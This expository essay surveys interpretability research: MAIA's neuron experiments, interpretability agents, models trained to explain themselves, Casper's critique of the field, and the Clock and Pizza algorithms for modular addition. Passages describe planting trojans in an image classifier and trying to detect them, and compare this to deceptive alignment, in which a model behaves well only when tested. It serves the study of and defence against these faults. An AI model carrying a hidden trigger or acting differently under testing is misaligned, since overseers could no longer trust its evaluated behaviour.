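FIND's agents could only send inputs and read outputs. The team's next agent, MAIA, has tools for experimenting on real vision models. Rott Shaham and colleagues built it on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text. When a user asks what a neuron responds to, MAIA writes Python programs that run experiments on that neuron until it can answer.

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes one run. MAIA first retrieved the photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, that activated the neuron most. They showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks. MAIA proposed that the neuron might respond to facial expressions, chins or neckties, and then generated and edited images to test each possibility separately. A program for the necktie hypothesis could look like this:

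```
prompts = ["a portrait of a child"]
edits = ["replace the collar with a bow tie"]
images, titles = tools.edit_images(prompts, edits)
activations, maps = system.neuron(images)
```

The third line generates a portrait and a second version of it with a bow tie. The last line runs both pictures through the vision model and returns the neuron's activation for each, with a map of the regions that activated it. In the run that CSAIL describes, adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the neuron's activation. That supports the necktie hypothesis, because the edit was supposed to leave the chin and expression unchanged. MAIA can then revise its description and test a narrower one. Rott Shaham and colleagues show it comparing a bow tie on a pet with one on a child, to check whether the response depends on the wearer.

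These experiments change the picture, while those in earlier sections changed a model's activations. Changing the picture can show what makes a neuron respond, but not how that response affects the rest of the network.

### How MAIA compared with people

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three vision models. The models were ResNet-152, which learned to classify photographs from human labels; DINO, which learned from unlabelled images; and the image encoder of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text. Eight human interpretability researchers described a quarter of the same neurons using the same tools as MAIA.

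The researchers scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activation on new images. GPT-4 turned each description into prompts for seven images that should activate the neuron and seven that shouldn't. A second copy of GPT-4 then chose the prompts that each description fitted best and worst, and the researchers generated images from those prompts and measured the neuron's response. A good description should produce a large difference in response between the two sets.

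In ResNet-152, the average difference was 1.57 for MILAN's descriptions, 2.17 for MAIA's and 2.81 for the experts'. In CLIP, the figures were 1.05, 1.66 and 1.40. In DINO, MAIA came between MILAN and the experts. Rott Shaham and colleagues say MAIA is often on a par with experts, which seems right for CLIP but generous for the other two models. The test is also better at ranking descriptions than at showing that any of them is complete. All the images come from the descriptions, so they may not reveal anything else a neuron responds to.

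The researchers also built 85 artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were known, including some that respond to one thing only in the presence of another, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges who saw the correct description preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time, and the experts' descriptions to MILAN's 83% of the time. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to the experts' 53% of the time. The experts had described only about 21 of these neurons, so this near-tie is weak evidence that MAIA does as well as they do.

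MAIA also helped to repair a classifier. A network had learned to recognize four breeds of dog from pictures in which each breed usually appeared against one type of background. When the researchers changed the backgrounds, its accuracy was only 73.1%. MAIA examined 50 neurons in the final layer and picked 22 that seemed to respond to the dog whatever the background. A classifier that used only those 22 reached 83.7%, compared with 75.7% for 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method. The statistical method reached 86.5% when it was given training data with balanced backgrounds, which MAIA never had.

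The researchers report that MAIA sometimes wrongly confirms its first hypothesis or draws conclusions from very few images. To limit confirmation bias, they let MAIA get image descriptions from a new instance of GPT-4V that has no access to the earlier experiments. The image tools also make mistakes, particularly when removing something from an image, so the researchers told MAIA to request replacements instead. A better image generator improved the scores, which suggests that the tools cause some of the errors. The researchers still want a person to supervise MAIA, and they warn that its failure to find a fault in a model is not evidence that the model has none.

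### Agents on language models

Neither project explained a working part of a real language model. MAIA's neurons were artificial or came from vision models, and Vicuna was only simulating a component. More recent agents do investigate language models. In 2025, Bissell and colleagues used agents for open-ended interpretability experiments, as Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), one agent directs several others, which extract sparse autoencoder features from a language model and explain them.

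In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues asked an agent to explain whole circuits. The colleagues include Torralba, Andreas and Rott Shaham, so the MIT team was partly testing its own approach. These circuits consist mostly of attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each attention step. One well-known circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to". Other researchers had already identified the heads that matter for this, and the agent had to find out what each one does.

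The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, could see which words a head attends to and convert an intermediate activation directly into scores for the next token. It could also copy activations between prompts (activation patching), as Marks and Tegmark had done. In each round, it listed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component.

The agent's explanations agreed fairly well with human explanations of six published circuits, but a much simpler baseline did about as well. In the baseline, Claude received one fixed batch of results and wrote its explanation in a single pass. This counts against the view that agents explain better because they choose their own experiments. Haklay and colleagues reply that the scores compare only final answers, so they don't measure whether the agent did better research. MAIA's results offer some support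 for the value of experiments, since its accuracy fell when the researchers removed its ability to generate images.

Khan and colleagues tested agents on 84 small transformers trained to follow short programs, so their circuits were already known. One computes what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". An early component marks each x, and a later attention head averages the marks. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes what it does and tests the proposal by intervention, starting again if the test refutes it.

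They ran HyVE with four language models. The best accuracy in sorting components into five types was 79%, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common type. The models' written descriptions scored at most 0.59 out of 1, although the best model identified the overall task for 83% of the circuits. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but then planned incomplete tests, wrote code that failed, or left questions unresolved. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded.

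HyVE did quite well on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a model not built for the purpose. It explained 8 of the 10 components correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and got 6 right and 3 partly right with GPT-5.4.

### Models that explain themselves

In November 2026, Zewe reported that Andreas hoped models would come to describe themselves accurately. Belinda Li, who had led the beaker experiments with Andreas, had already made a first attempt at this with Guo and other colleagues in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026), which they released in November 2025 and later revised. They trained "explainer" models to answer three kinds of question about a "target" model.

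One question is which inputs activate a particular direction in the target's activations. The explainer receives the direction itself, inserted in place of a word's embedding, and writes a description such as "city names". The correct answers come from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written labels for sparse autoencoder features.

Another question is about activation patching. If the target reads "Paris is the capital of" but receives an activation from the same sentence about Rome, does its answer change, and to what? The last question is how the target would answer a multiple-choice problem if the hint included in it were removed. The researchers got the correct answers to both questions by running the experiment on the target.

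When a model explains "itself," the explainer is a fine-tuned copy, and the original model it describes stays fixed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right when each model explained either its own original version or the other model.

| Target | Experiment | Trained copy of the target | The other model, trained | The target, untrained |
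|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Activation patching | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Activation patching | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Removing a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Removing a hint | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

Training made a very large difference, and the copy outscored the other model every time, by 7 to 25 points. Li and colleagues attribute the copy's advantage to "privileged access", meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computations more accurately than other models can.

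But much of the copy's advantage in the patching results must come from something other than reading its own internal states. When the researchers trained explainers without showing them the activation, accuracy fell only from 64.0 to 59.9% for Qwen and from 48.6 to 45.2% for Llama, still better than the other model did with the activation. The copy is probably just good at predicting how the original would answer the prompt, since it has nearly the same knowledge. The hint experiment doesn't involve activations either.

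Describing directions is a better test of access to internal states, but related models can match or beat the target's own copy at this task. A language model scored each description out of 100 against Neuronpedia's label. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, its own copy scored 76.2 and Qwen scored 70.3. The older Llama-3-8B and an instruction-tuned version of the target effectively tied with the copy, at 77.0 and 77.1. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, the instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 and the target's own copy only 43.5.

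Similarity between the explainer's activations and the target's seems to matter, and Li and colleagues also conclude that it predicts how well an explainer will do. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 when it had to learn to read the target's activations from scratch, and 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models.

Their more practical finding is that the copy needs few examples. The full training set appears to contain about four million features. With only 1,024 per layer, or roughly 32,000 in all, the copy reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure. It then roughly matched or beat a baseline that had the full set and reused the label of the most similar training feature.

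### Checking the explanations

An AI system can write a fluent explanation that is wrong, and a good score doesn't rule this out, because the answers used for scoring may be wrong too. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. In 43.5% of these cases, the Neuronpedia label was faulty. One feature, for instance, responded to phrases like "rather than", and the explainer correctly described it as marking contrasts, but Neuronpedia's label was about computational processes. The judge was at fault in 11% of cases, and in another 18% the feature was active so rarely that it was hard to describe. Only about 27% were mistakes by the explainer.

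The explainers may therefore be better than their scores suggest. But the researchers looked only at the failures. If an explainer learns to repeat a wrong label, the judge gives it full marks, so this audit wouldn't find the error.

They also used a score that doesn't compare descriptions with labels. A language model called a simulator reads a description $E$ and predicts how strongly the direction $v$ should be active at each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values, averaged over many texts $x$:

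$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(h_t(x)\cdot v,\;\hat a_t(x,E)\big)\Big].$$

By this measure, the explainer's descriptions (0.451) were slightly better than Neuronpedia's own labels (0.433). This is encouraging, but the check isn't fully independent, because the researchers trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels.

Human explanations aren't a perfect standard either. Haklay and colleagues found that their agent disagreed with a published description of one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When they checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent graded against the published description could lose points for describing this head accurately.

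Another problem with published answers is that the agent may already know them. When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit for sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, it listed the heads and their functions without running any experiments. It had never mentioned recognizing the circuit while analyzing it, and its explanations weren't perfect, so the researchers could easily have missed the problem. To see how much it relied on memory, they mixed scrambled data into its experimental results. Moderate scrambling made little difference, but heavy scrambling lowered the scores substantially. Memory alone therefore can't explain the agent's performance, though it may have helped. Memory may also have contributed to HyVE's success on Llama-3-8B, since that circuit was public too.

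Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model's output. The researchers swap the weights that control where each head looks, then separately those that control what it writes, and average the two changes in the output to get a distance between the heads. An agent that has understood a circuit should put heads that are close together in the same group. For head $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $b_i$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is the average over all heads of

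$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}.$$

On the five circuits tested, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and the human experts' scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent beat the single-pass baseline on only two circuits, so this measure also shows no consistent benefit from running experiments. The test scores only the groups, so an agent that described every head wrongly could still get a perfect score.

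Benchmarks such as FIND and the small transformers built by Khan and colleagues avoid both doubtful labels and remembered answers, but success on them may not carry over to large models that nobody designed. Li and colleagues' questions about patching and hints avoid doubtful labels on real models because the experiment supplies the answer. A trained explainer can then save time by predicting the result. The researchers still insist that people check such self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. Their position is more cautious than Andreas's hope of doing without external tools, which the training still needs to supply its answers.

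## Usefulness as the test of an explanation

An explanation can agree with a published label and predict a neuron's activations without helping anyone decide whether a model is safe to use. Stephen Casper thinks most explanations are like this. He made the case in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, twelve blog posts that he began in February 2023 as a doctoral student in Hadfield-Menell's group. In the opening post, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), he calls interpretability research "not very productive" and possibly "on course to stay this way". He admits that he worded this to provoke, but a dataset at the time listed 5,199 interpretability papers, and he saw few tools from them that engineers could use.

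*Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey that Casper co-wrote, covers more than 300 works on the internals of networks. In an online comment, Casper listed the survey's examples of papers that had put interpretability tools to use, and there were only 12. Nine used the tools to construct inputs that fool a network, and two used them to edit a network by hand with a predictable result. The remaining paper reverse-engineered part of a network, though Casper doubts that such methods will work beyond toy problems. Two of the nine came from Andreas and his colleagues, and one of those introduced MILAN, the neuron-captioning system.

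### Explanations as hypotheses

For Casper, interpretability includes any method that helps people predict or describe something new about a system. Probes and circuit diagrams are therefore judged against much simpler methods, such as trying unusual inputs or looking through the data. He thinks a method should get no extra credit for being difficult or for looking inside the network.

In an interview with the AI safety podcaster Daniel Filan, Casper said that explaining a mechanism takes two steps, forming a hypothesis about what the network computes and then testing it. A striking picture of what activates a neuron completes only the first step. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, he lists three ways to show that an explanation is useful. Researchers can use it to predict how the model will handle interesting new inputs, to change the model's behaviour by editing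 its parameters, or to replace the model with a simpler program that does the same job. By this standard, MAIA's repair of the dog-breed classifier is better evidence of a useful explanation than its captions are.

Casper thinks much of the field stops at the first step. Papers tend to show the neurons with the clearest pictures, although a neuron picked at random usually gives a less clear one. Researchers also choose tasks that a short program could solve, which makes it easy to guess what the network might be doing. He doubts that skill at such guessing will carry over to the tasks engineers use neural networks for, which nobody knows how to program.

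Casper also objects to missing baselines. Some researchers generate an image that strongly activates a neuron, then confirm their interpretation of the neuron with real photographs that also activate it, when they could have started with the photographs. He points to a 2020 experiment in which people predicted neurons' responses better from real images than from generated ones.

Casper also complains that AI safety researchers rename old problems and then work on them in isolation. His main example is superposition, which he thinks closely resembles what other machine-learning researchers had long studied as "disentanglement". In a later exchange, he said this had caused confusion and insularity.

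### Attacks as explanations

Casper's main practical interest is finding faults, so he thinks research on interpretability and on attacking networks belong together. Anyone who can construct an input that reliably fools a network has learned something about it. Filan gave the example of a program that researchers trained to beat the best Go-playing systems. The program is weak in general, and a person could beat it after a day or two of lessons. But a decent player can study its games, copy its strategy and beat the stronger system too.

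Attacks also suggest a limit on explanations that people can follow. Casper described a 2019 experiment in which researchers altered images very slightly so that a network would misclassify them, then gave each image the wrong label that the alteration was meant to produce. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people. A new network trained on these images still classified unaltered images fairly well. The faint alterations must therefore contain information about the classes in a form that people can't see. An explanation made only of concepts that people recognize would leave this information out.

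A model with a trojan behaves normally on standard tests and misbehaves only when a trigger appears. Casper compares this to deceptive alignment, a feared problem in which a model behaves well during testing because it is being tested. He thinks the two problems are technically similar, and trojans have the advantage that researchers plant them and therefore know the right answer.

### Twelve trojans

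Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, turned this into a test. They planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, by altering a tiny part of its training data and then training it for two more passes. For a patch trojan, they pasted a small picture into one image in 3,000 and changed that image's label. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

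| Type of trojan (four of each) | Trigger | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | A clownfish turns any image into an "albatross" | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture applied to the whole image | Elephant skin turns any image into "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that happens to be in the photograph | A fork turns any image into a "cicada" | 31–43% |

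The researchers first tested 16 saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that contributed most to a network's decision. They made the task easy by supplying images that already contained a patch, and measured how well each method's highlighting matched the patch's position. As a baseline they used an edge detector, which outlines shapes in an image without using the network. Most of the methods struggled to beat it.

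Someone looking for an unknown fault has no images of the trigger. The researchers therefore turned to feature synthesis, which builds a trigger from scratch. The simplest version starts with a random patch $\delta$ and adjusts its pixels to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\log p(\text{target class}\mid x \text{ with } \tau(\delta) \text{ pasted in})\big],$$

where $x$ is a random image and $\tau$ is a random transformation and position. The patch has to work in many images and positions, but it often ends up looking like coloured noise. Casper had earlier helped to develop a variant that adjusts the internal settings of an image generator instead of individual pixels, so the patches look more like objects.

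The researchers tested seven existing synthesis methods and two new ones. One new method retrains the image generator to produce a family of patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches for natural images that produce activations similar to those of the synthetic patches, then keeps the ones that fool the network best.

For each trojan and each method, people saw ten images and had to pick the trigger from eight options. A thousand people took part, 100 for each of the nine methods and another 100 who saw the images from all nine together. The best single method led people to the right answer 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. If everyone who didn't recognize the trigger guessed at random, the share $k$ who did recognize it satisfies

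$$k+\tfrac18(1-k)=0.49, \qquad k\approx 0.42.$$

Showing people every method's images together worked slightly better than using any single method, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Three methods, including one built to detect trojans, showed no convincing sign of success, and no method helped people find the style trojans. Visualizing the neuron for the target class worked better than visualizing internal neurons that seemed to feed into it. Casper and colleagues take this as a warning about trying to understand a model's overall behaviour from a few internal neurons.

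The test is good because it has known answers and a real baseline, but it is also lenient. It provides a list of eight possible faults that includes the right one, which engineers don't have in practice. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn trojans especially strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. Casper also contributed to three of the four best methods, which made an outside test desirable.

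### The competition

The group opened the problem to the public from September 2023 to March 2024. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists prizes of $4,000 for beating the 49% record and $1,000 for each of four secret trojans, which the researchers had planted in the same network but not described in the paper. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yun's team set a new record with an improved version of the retrained image generator.

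Five entries tried to find the secret trojans, and their guesses show how the methods fail.

| Entry | Spoon (labelled "lawn mower") | Carrot ("drum") | Chair ("coho salmon") | Potted plant ("punching bag") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore and colleagues | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
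| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves go with a punching bag, so the method probably found what the network normally associates with the class rather than the planted fault. Nguyen used SNAFUE, one of the best methods in the group's own test.

Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, works with words. It uses CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, to turn a concept $c$ such as "carrot" into a direction $v_c$ in the classifier's activation space. It then measures how much a small step in that direction would raise the score $z_k$ for class $k$:

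$$S_{c,k}=\nabla_h z_k(h)\cdot v_c .$$

Many ordinary concepts would have a high score for "drum", so Nicolson computed the same score for a clean network and ranked concepts by the difference, which should remove those that normally go with drums. Yun's team also compared the trojaned network with a clean one, so the only two entries that found all four secret trojans both relied on a network without the fault. Someone checking a fine-tuned model may have the original for comparison, but there is usually no such copy for a new model.

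Across the two studies, people found every patch and natural-feature trojan using more than one method. The style trojans remained unsolved. All this work was on an image classifier, and Casper and colleagues propose testing language models and real-world faults next.

### A challenge for mechanists

Casper designed another test for researchers who try to recover the algorithm inside a network. He invented two secret rules for labelling data, trained a small network on each, and asked people to recover the rules from the networks. Researchers usually choose their own examples, so he thought a solution would be one of the first clear cases of mechanistic interpretability solving a problem that had not been chosen for being solvable.

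One network sorted MNIST's handwritten digits into two classes with about 96% accuracy. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) found that the activations of the network's 200-neuron layer formed a V when plotted for all the images. Images at the corner were in class 0, and images along the arms were in class 1. The neurons for one arm responded to a particular "1", which Casper had given as a hint, and those for the other arm responded to its negative. The researchers proposed that the network puts an image in class 1 if it closely resembles either that "1" or its negative.

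To test this, they switched off the 48 neurons that detected the "1". The network then did no better than chance on images resembling the "1" and almost as well as before on images resembling the negative. Switching off the 31 neurons for the negative had the opposite effect. They also used causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other images that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true. About 93 to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

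Casper's actual rule used distance. An image was in class 1 if the sum of its pixel differences from the "1" was either small or large. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had instead multiplied each pixel $x_i$ by $c_i-\tfrac12$, where $c_i$ is the corresponding pixel of the "1", and added up the results. The two rules are nearly the same. If every $c_i$ is 0 or 1, then

$$\sum_i|x_i-c_i|=\sum_i c_i-2\sum_i x_i\big(c_i-\tfrac12\big),$$

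so one sum fixes the other. They differ only because some pixels in the "1" are grey. Casper called the solution a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. But he also mentions that one person found the rule from the hint just by playing with the network, without any analysis of its insides. By his own standards, that baseline matters.

The other network was a one-layer transformer that labelled pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112. Casper's rule combined three curved or straight boundaries with a repeating pattern, and the network got 98.6% of all pairs right. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that it did most of the work with its embeddings. To a good approximation, it gives the pair $(x,y)$ the label 1 when

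$$a_1(x)+b_1(y)>t_1 \quad\text{and}\quad a_2(x)+b_2(y)>t_2,$$

where $a_1$, $b_1$, $a_2$ and $b_2$ are simply lists of learned numbers. Causal scrubbing preserved about 94% of the answers. The researchers argued that nobody could recover Casper's rule from the network, because the network had never learned it. It had mostly memorized the training pairs in compressed form and filled in the gaps.

Casper accepted this as a solution, "just with an asterisk". He concluded that it is a mistake to expect a neat program inside every network, since some only interpolate between examples. This would also weaken the hope of learning new facts about the world by taking a successful model apart. He added that grokking had so far appeared only in toy settings and hadn't helped people analyze networks in practice, which directly challenges the physics approach.

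Someone else then explained the same transformer differently in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*. In this account, the network learns a pattern for each value of $x$, such as "0 up to some cutoff in $y$, then 1". Four of its 1,024 feed-forward neurons reproduced 98.7% of its answers. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had also expected nothing of interest in the attention step. Replacing the attention patterns of all eight heads with their averages left 92.9% of the answers unchanged, but keeping the original patterns in two of the heads raised this to 98.9%.

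The post raises the question of how to tell which account is right, since the earlier one had already passed causal scrubbing. The two accounts may be closer than they look. If $b_1$ falls steadily as $y$ grows and $b_2$ rises, each inequality sets a cutoff for every value of $x$, and together they can produce five of the six patterns in Casper's rule. Even so, two careful analyses produced different descriptions of a tiny network whose rule was known. Casper found the contrast interesting and offered another $500 to charity as a prize.

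### Replies to Casper

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replied to the opening post that a line of research might not have produced useful tools yet because a necessary part is still missing. He thought this would be a good excuse only if researchers had a clear plan for what the missing part would make possible. Casper said he knew of no detailed plan of this kind. Neel Nanda offered superposition as an example, since researchers at Anthropic thought they had to understand it before they could understand circuits in language models.

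Greenblatt also said Casper's definition was so broad that he was no longer sure what *wasn't* interpretability. This breadth makes the sweeping verdict harder to assess, because a cleverly chosen test input could count as a success for interpretability. The definition is more useful as a reason to compare different kinds of method on the same task.

A reader of *Takeaways* defended toy problems because more people can work on them, each attempt takes few resources, and they isolate one difficulty at a time. They also give researchers a place to improve new methods that may perform badly at first. Casper doesn't oppose exploratory work, but he objects that it makes up most of the interpretability research in AI safety.

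Filan's deeper argument for basic science was that a better theory might explain features that people currently can't make sense of, just as a theorem can make a baffling pattern in mathematics obvious. He also described a result showing that someone can plant a trojan in a two-layer network so that finding it is as hard as a difficult problem in graph theory, even for a person who can read every weight, so no tool is likely to find every trojan. Filan concluded that researchers may need to build networks whose structure makes them easier to understand, and that toy problems could show which structures help.

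Casper was sympathetic to building more interpretable networks, which he thinks the field neglects. But he gave Filan three reasons for putting applications first: powerful AI may arrive soon, most interpretability work in AI safety already aims at basic understanding, and practical tests give a clearer signal of progress. I think the last argument is weaker if the test is as lenient as a choice from eight options.

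### How his forecasts have fared

Casper told Filan that automation would become central to interpretability, and work on automated agents at MIT and elsewhere suggests that the field is moving that way. He also expected forming hypotheses to be harder than testing them. Khan and colleagues found the opposite with their stronger agents, which usually formed sensible hypotheses but tested them badly. However, the circuits in that study were small and followed short programs, and Casper says hypotheses come easily in such cases.

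His main criticism, that the tools don't beat simpler ones, has held up fairly well. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an outsider's history of the field, reports that attempts to use maps of models' internals for practical work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods, though it also describes mechanistic interpretability as starting to feel exciting again. Nanda's example of superposition led to a more specific test, because sparse autoencoders are meant to untangle it. Tegmark's group has since compared the autoencoders with ordinary probes.

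Casper wanted later challenges to move beyond toy networks, but they often still use them. For example, Bau Lab publishes a small trained network each month in *Mech Interp Puzzles* for people to reverse-engineer, and planned to resume the series in September 2026 after a summer break. One of these networks counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten.

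## Does training produce one identifiable algorithm?

The two conflicting accounts of Casper's transformer described a single trained network. Another difficulty is that a second network trained on the same data may reach the same answers by a different method. If that is common, analyzing one network reveals little about the next. Researchers have studied this mostly with modular addition, a task with known answers that a one-layer network can learn perfectly.

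### The Clock: adding angles

On a clock face, the hours sit 30 degrees apart. Adding 3 hours to 10 o'clock means adding 90 degrees to 300 degrees, which gives 390 degrees. That is a full turn plus 30 degrees, so the answer is 1 o'clock. The same method works for any modulus $p$ if each number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/p$ radians. The whole number $k$, called the frequency, sets how many places apart consecutive numbers sit, and is 1 on an ordinary clock.

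The embeddings in many trained networks do form such circles, with $\mathbf{E}_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$. But a network works with coordinates, and adding two points' coordinates doesn't add their angles. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, concluded that a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113 gets round this with two trigonometric identities:

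$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb.$$

For 10 and 3 on the clock face, the coordinates are $(0.5,-0.87)$ and $(0,1)$. The identities give $(0.87,0.5)$, which is the point at 30 degrees. The network then scores every candidate answer $c$ by

$$Q_{abc}=\cos w(a+b)\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\sin wc=\cos w(a+b-c),$$

which is largest when $c$ is correct. This is the Clock algorithm. It has to multiply a number that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this, because it computes weights from the input and then multiplies vectors from the same input by them.

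One circle leaves little margin for error. With $p=59$ and $k=1$, the correct answer scores 1 and the answers on either side score 0.994. Networks usually learn several circles with different frequencies and sum their scores. With frequencies of 3, 17 and 44, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores about 1.94.

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. A weighted sum of cosines at those frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing those frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

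### The Pizza: averaging the embeddings

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) brought together Tegmark's and Andreas's groups to study what happens if attention can't multiply. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input. The embeddings formed circles in both kinds of network.

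With constant attention, the next layer receives only the sum of the two embeddings, or equivalently their midpoint. Another pair of identities shows where the midpoint lies:

$$\tfrac12(\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b)=\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The direction of the midpoint depends on the sum of the inputs, and its distance from the centre depends on their difference. For 10 and 3 on the clock face, the midpoint is $(0.25,0.07)$, at an angle of 15 degrees, which is half the 30 degrees of the answer. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, the midpoint is $(-0.93,-0.25)$, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. Each answer has its own line, and the region closest to that line forms a pair of opposite pizza slices.

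To read off the answer, the network has to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the point is on. Absolute values do both, because

$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t,$$

with an error of at most 0.17. An ordinary feed-forward layer can compute them, since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The resulting scores are approximately

$$Q_{abc}=\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

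This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. The factor is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the pairs in $1+7$ and $2+8$ both have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint doesn't determine whether the answer is 8 or 10. An odd modulus like 59 has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak scores.

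Zhong and colleagues ran the feed-forward layer on every possible input and checked that it doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later described the layer's method as a form of numerical integration.

### Telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures that distinguish the formulas. One, gradient symmetricity, compares how the score for an answer responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. If the network uses only their sum, the two responses are identical and the measure is 1. In the Clock formula, the responses differ in direction by the angle $w(a-b)$, so their similarity is $\cos w(a-b)$, which averages zero over all input pairs.

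Distance irrelevance looks at the scores of correct answers. The researchers group the input pairs by their difference $d=a-b$ and compute

$$q=\frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of the standard deviation among pairs with difference } d}{\text{standard deviation among all pairs}}.$$

A perfect Pizza gives the same score to all pairs with the same difference, so $q=0$. A perfect Clock gives every correct answer the same score, which would make $q$ zero divided by zero, so for a real Clock-like network $q$ depends on the network's imperfections. A low $q$ is much better evidence for a Pizza than a high $q$ is for a Clock, and Zhong and colleagues use it mainly in that way.

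| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The network with constant attention fits the Pizza description very closely. The other network is clearly different, but its gradient symmetricity is 0.33, while the Clock formula implies zero.

To move between the two, Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary and constant attention in varying proportions. They replaced the attention matrix $M$ with

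$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)J,$$

where $J$ is a matrix of ones and $\alpha$ is the "attention rate". As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like. Wider networks switched at a higher rate, possibly because extra width makes the feed-forward layer more powerful while each attention weight is still a single number.

These results cover only networks with circular embeddings, which made up 34% of the one-layer transformers and about 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. In other networks, the embeddings formed a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. These networks had also learned the task, but the researchers left the study of their algorithms for later work. They therefore did not establish that training produced either a Clock or a Pizza in most of their networks.

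### Several copies in one network

A single network can also run several imperfect copies of an algorithm at once. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the constant-attention network's embeddings, the network answered 32.8% of questions correctly and failed when the inputs differed by particular amounts, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4%, or 99.7% according to a footnote. More circles help because they have different frequencies, so two inputs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

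The network also had three companion circles at double the frequency of the first three. Doubling the frequency turns nearly opposite numbers into neighbours. The contribution from a companion circle is

$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

For nearly opposite inputs, $\cos w(a-b)$ is close to $-1$, so the companion supports the correct answer where the main circle is weakest. For nearby inputs, the companion counts against the correct answer, but the main circle is strong there. The companions reached only 16.7% accuracy on their own, while all six circles together reached 100%.

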